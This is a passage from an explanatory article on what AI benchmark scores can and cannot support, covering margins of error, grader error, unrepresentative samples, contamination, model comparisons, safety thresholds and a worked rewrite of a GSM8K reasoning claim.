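| It would solve about 62.5% of problems like these | A defined range of problems, a fair and unseen sample from it, and a margin of error |
| It is better at them than another model | Comparable conditions and a difference too large to be chance |
| Its ability is 153 on some scale | Evidence that one scale fits the results |
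| It is twice as able, or improving twice as fast | A true zero for the amount, equal units for the rate |
| It has passed a threshold | A reason for the threshold and a margin of error on the relevant side |
| It can't do something, or never would | A serious attempt to make it happen |

The claims aren't listed in order of difficulty. A threshold claim, for example, doesn't need equal units, and a claim that a model can't do something may not involve a scale at all.

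Even the simplest claim can be wrong if the grading is inaccurate. Many benchmarks now use a language model as the grader. Suppose the grader accepts a tenth of the wrong answers and rejects one right answer in forty. A model that solved 240 of 400 problems would lose credit for 6 right answers and gain credit for 16 wrong ones, so its reported score would be 250. The international network recommends checking automated grades against human ones on a representative sample.

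### From these problems to others like them

Statistics can help most with the claim about similar problems. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), calls a model's performance on a fixed set of questions its "benchmark accuracy" and its performance on all similar questions its "generalized accuracy". Evaluators often publish one number without saying which they mean.

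If the questions are a random sample and the model attempts each once, the usual 95% margin of error for generalized accuracy is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. With p = 0.625 and n = 400, the margin is 4.7 percentage points, so the model would probably solve between 57.8% and 67.2% of similar problems. With 1,600 questions, the margin would be half as large.

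Running the same questions again helps much less. Suppose the model always solves 200 of the 400, always fails 100, and has an even chance on the remaining 100. Its average is 62.5%, and the margins are roughly these:

| Runs per question | Margin for these 400 questions | Margin for similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 0.8 points | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 0.2 points | 4.1 points |

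Repeated runs soon show almost exactly how good the model is at these 400 questions, but they can't show how much easier or harder a different 400 might have been. NIST's *New Report* explains that two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark while the evidence that they differ on similar questions remains weak.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and also tried a statistical model that resembles item response theory. The statistical model gave smaller margins of error for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. It also separated differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on both a set of table puzzles and a set about logical fallacies. Their results varied more from one question to the next on the tables, but they were less consistent when repeating a question on the fallacies.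 An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore favour extra questions for the tables and consider extra runs for the fallacies.

### When the sample isn't fair

The formula assumes that someone drew the questions at random from the problems the claim covers. That is easy for sums with up to six digits, because a computer can generate them at random. Nobody has a list of all mathematical problems to draw from, and anyone who made one would have to decide how much of it should be geometry.

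Suppose an evaluator wants a range of problems that is half algebra and half geometry, and a model solves 80% of algebra problems and 40% of geometry problems. The model should score 60%. If the evaluator uses a collection from the internet that is nine-tenths algebra, the model will score about 76%, and a larger collection with the same mix will only make the wrong score look more precise. Publishing separate scores for algebra and geometry would let readers correct for the mix.

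Some gaps can't be corrected because the sample contains no problems of the missing kind. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't show how well the model handles large numbers, which are often difficult for language models.

Contamination, where the training data included the test questions or close copies of them, breaks the calculation in a different way. Suppose the model in the example has memorised the answers to 100 of the 400 questions and can solve half of the others. It gets 100 + 150 = 250 right, or 62.5%, but it would solve only 50% of new problems, well below the interval's lower limit of 57.8%. If the benchmark had 1,600 questions and the model had memorised a quarter of them, the interval would narrow to between 60.1% and 64.9%,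 and its lower limit would be even further above 50%.

The usual consistency checks won't reveal this. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes a coding benchmark whose rankings barely change when it is rerun, but its questions come from a popular tutorial website, and the best-scoring models are the ones that trained on that site. Questions that no developer could have seen provide better evidence. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on data withheld from their developers. Keeping questions secret removes one of the main reasons to distrust a sample, though it doesn't make the sample representative.

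Even with a fair sample of questions, evaluators can bias a score by choosing which result to report. With one run per question, chance typically moves the score in the example by about 1.25 points. If a developer tries ten equally good prompts and reports the best score, that score will be about two points too high on average. Trying several prompts can still be reasonable, since a model may score below its ability with a poor one. The developer can avoid the bias by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

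### Better than another model

Suppose J solves 250 of the 400 problems and K solves 238. How likely this three-point lead is to hold on similar problems depends on how much their successes overlap. If J alone solved 20 problems and K alone solved 8, the margin of error on the lead is about 2.6 points, so J is probably better. If J alone solved 80 and K alone solved 68, the totals are the same, but the margin is about 6 points and K could easily be the better model. If a report gives only the two totals, readers can't tell which case applies.

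First place on a benchmark is often less certain than it looks. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used surveys of about 4,200 families to try to predict how American teenagers' lives would turn out. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* reports that, for school grades, the winner changed in more than half of the cases when researchers redrew the test sample from the same data.

A report should make a general claim such as "J is better at mathematics" only if J's reliable lead on one test also appears on other reasonable tests of mathematics. Otherwise, the report should name the kinds of problem on which J leads.

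### Thresholds and things a model can't do

A company might promise extra safeguards for any model that can solve 60% of a set of dangerous tasks. If its new model solves 57% of 400 sample tasks, the margin of error is 4.9 points, so the true rate could be as high as 61.9%. The company can report that the model scored below the threshold, but not that its true rate is clearly below it. If a mistake could do serious harm, it makes sense to add the safeguards once the upper end of the margin reaches 60%.

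The threshold also needs justification. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats the decision to act on a score as a separate step with its own conditions: the rule should reflect the costs and benefits, treat groups of people fairly, and not have harmful side effects. Even a perfectly accurate score of 57% is not reassuring if a model that solves 30% of the tasks is already dangerous.

A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The prompt may have been unclear, or the model may have needed a tool or more time. Some abilities also show up only occasionally. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it will fail ten times in a row about 90% of the time, but an attacker who can try a thousand times will almost certainly succeed. A report should therefore say how many attempts the testers made and what help they gave the model, and claim only that the model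 failed under those conditions.

The Fragile Families Challenge shows how hard it is to draw broader conclusions from benchmark results. All 160 teams predicted life outcomes poorly. The best score for any outcome was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. These results show that life outcomes are hard to predict with data of this kind, but not that predicting them is impossible. The data set was small for its 12,942 variables, and when researchers later interviewed 40 of the children's families, they found causes that the surveys had missed, such as one child's strong support from people outside the immediate family.

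When a benchmark tests for a tendency, such as breaking into other people's computers, a result with no failures can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but only for situations like those in the test.

### Rewriting a claim about reasoning

Claims based on GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, can easily extend beyond school mathematics. Its creators describe the problems as "useful for probing the informal reasoning ability of large language models". Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but want more clarity when people use the results to make claims about logical reasoning. The problems also require reading and arithmetic, and models do significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because of contamination.

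Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 GSM8K problems, and it solves 900. The developer then writes 1,000 new problems in the same style, and it solves 840. Building on the creators' description, the developer might be tempted to write that the model's 90% score demonstrates strong reasoning ability. The results support this instead:

> The model solved 900 of 1,000 GSM8K problems in one run, with a calculator. It solved 840 of 1,000 new problems written in the same style. We expect it to solve between 82% and 86% of further problems of this kind. The lower score on new problems suggests that it had seen some GSM8K problems, or very similar ones, in training. We have not tested whether its mistakes come from reading, arithmetic or logic.

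To claim anything about reasoning, the developer would have to rate how much reading, arithmetic and logic each problem demands, as Zhou and colleagues did with their 18 scales, and check that the model still succeeds as the logic gets harder while the reading and arithmetic stay easy. Even then, the claim would cover only reasoning in school maths problems. The developer would need to test legal or scientific reasoning before making claims about either.
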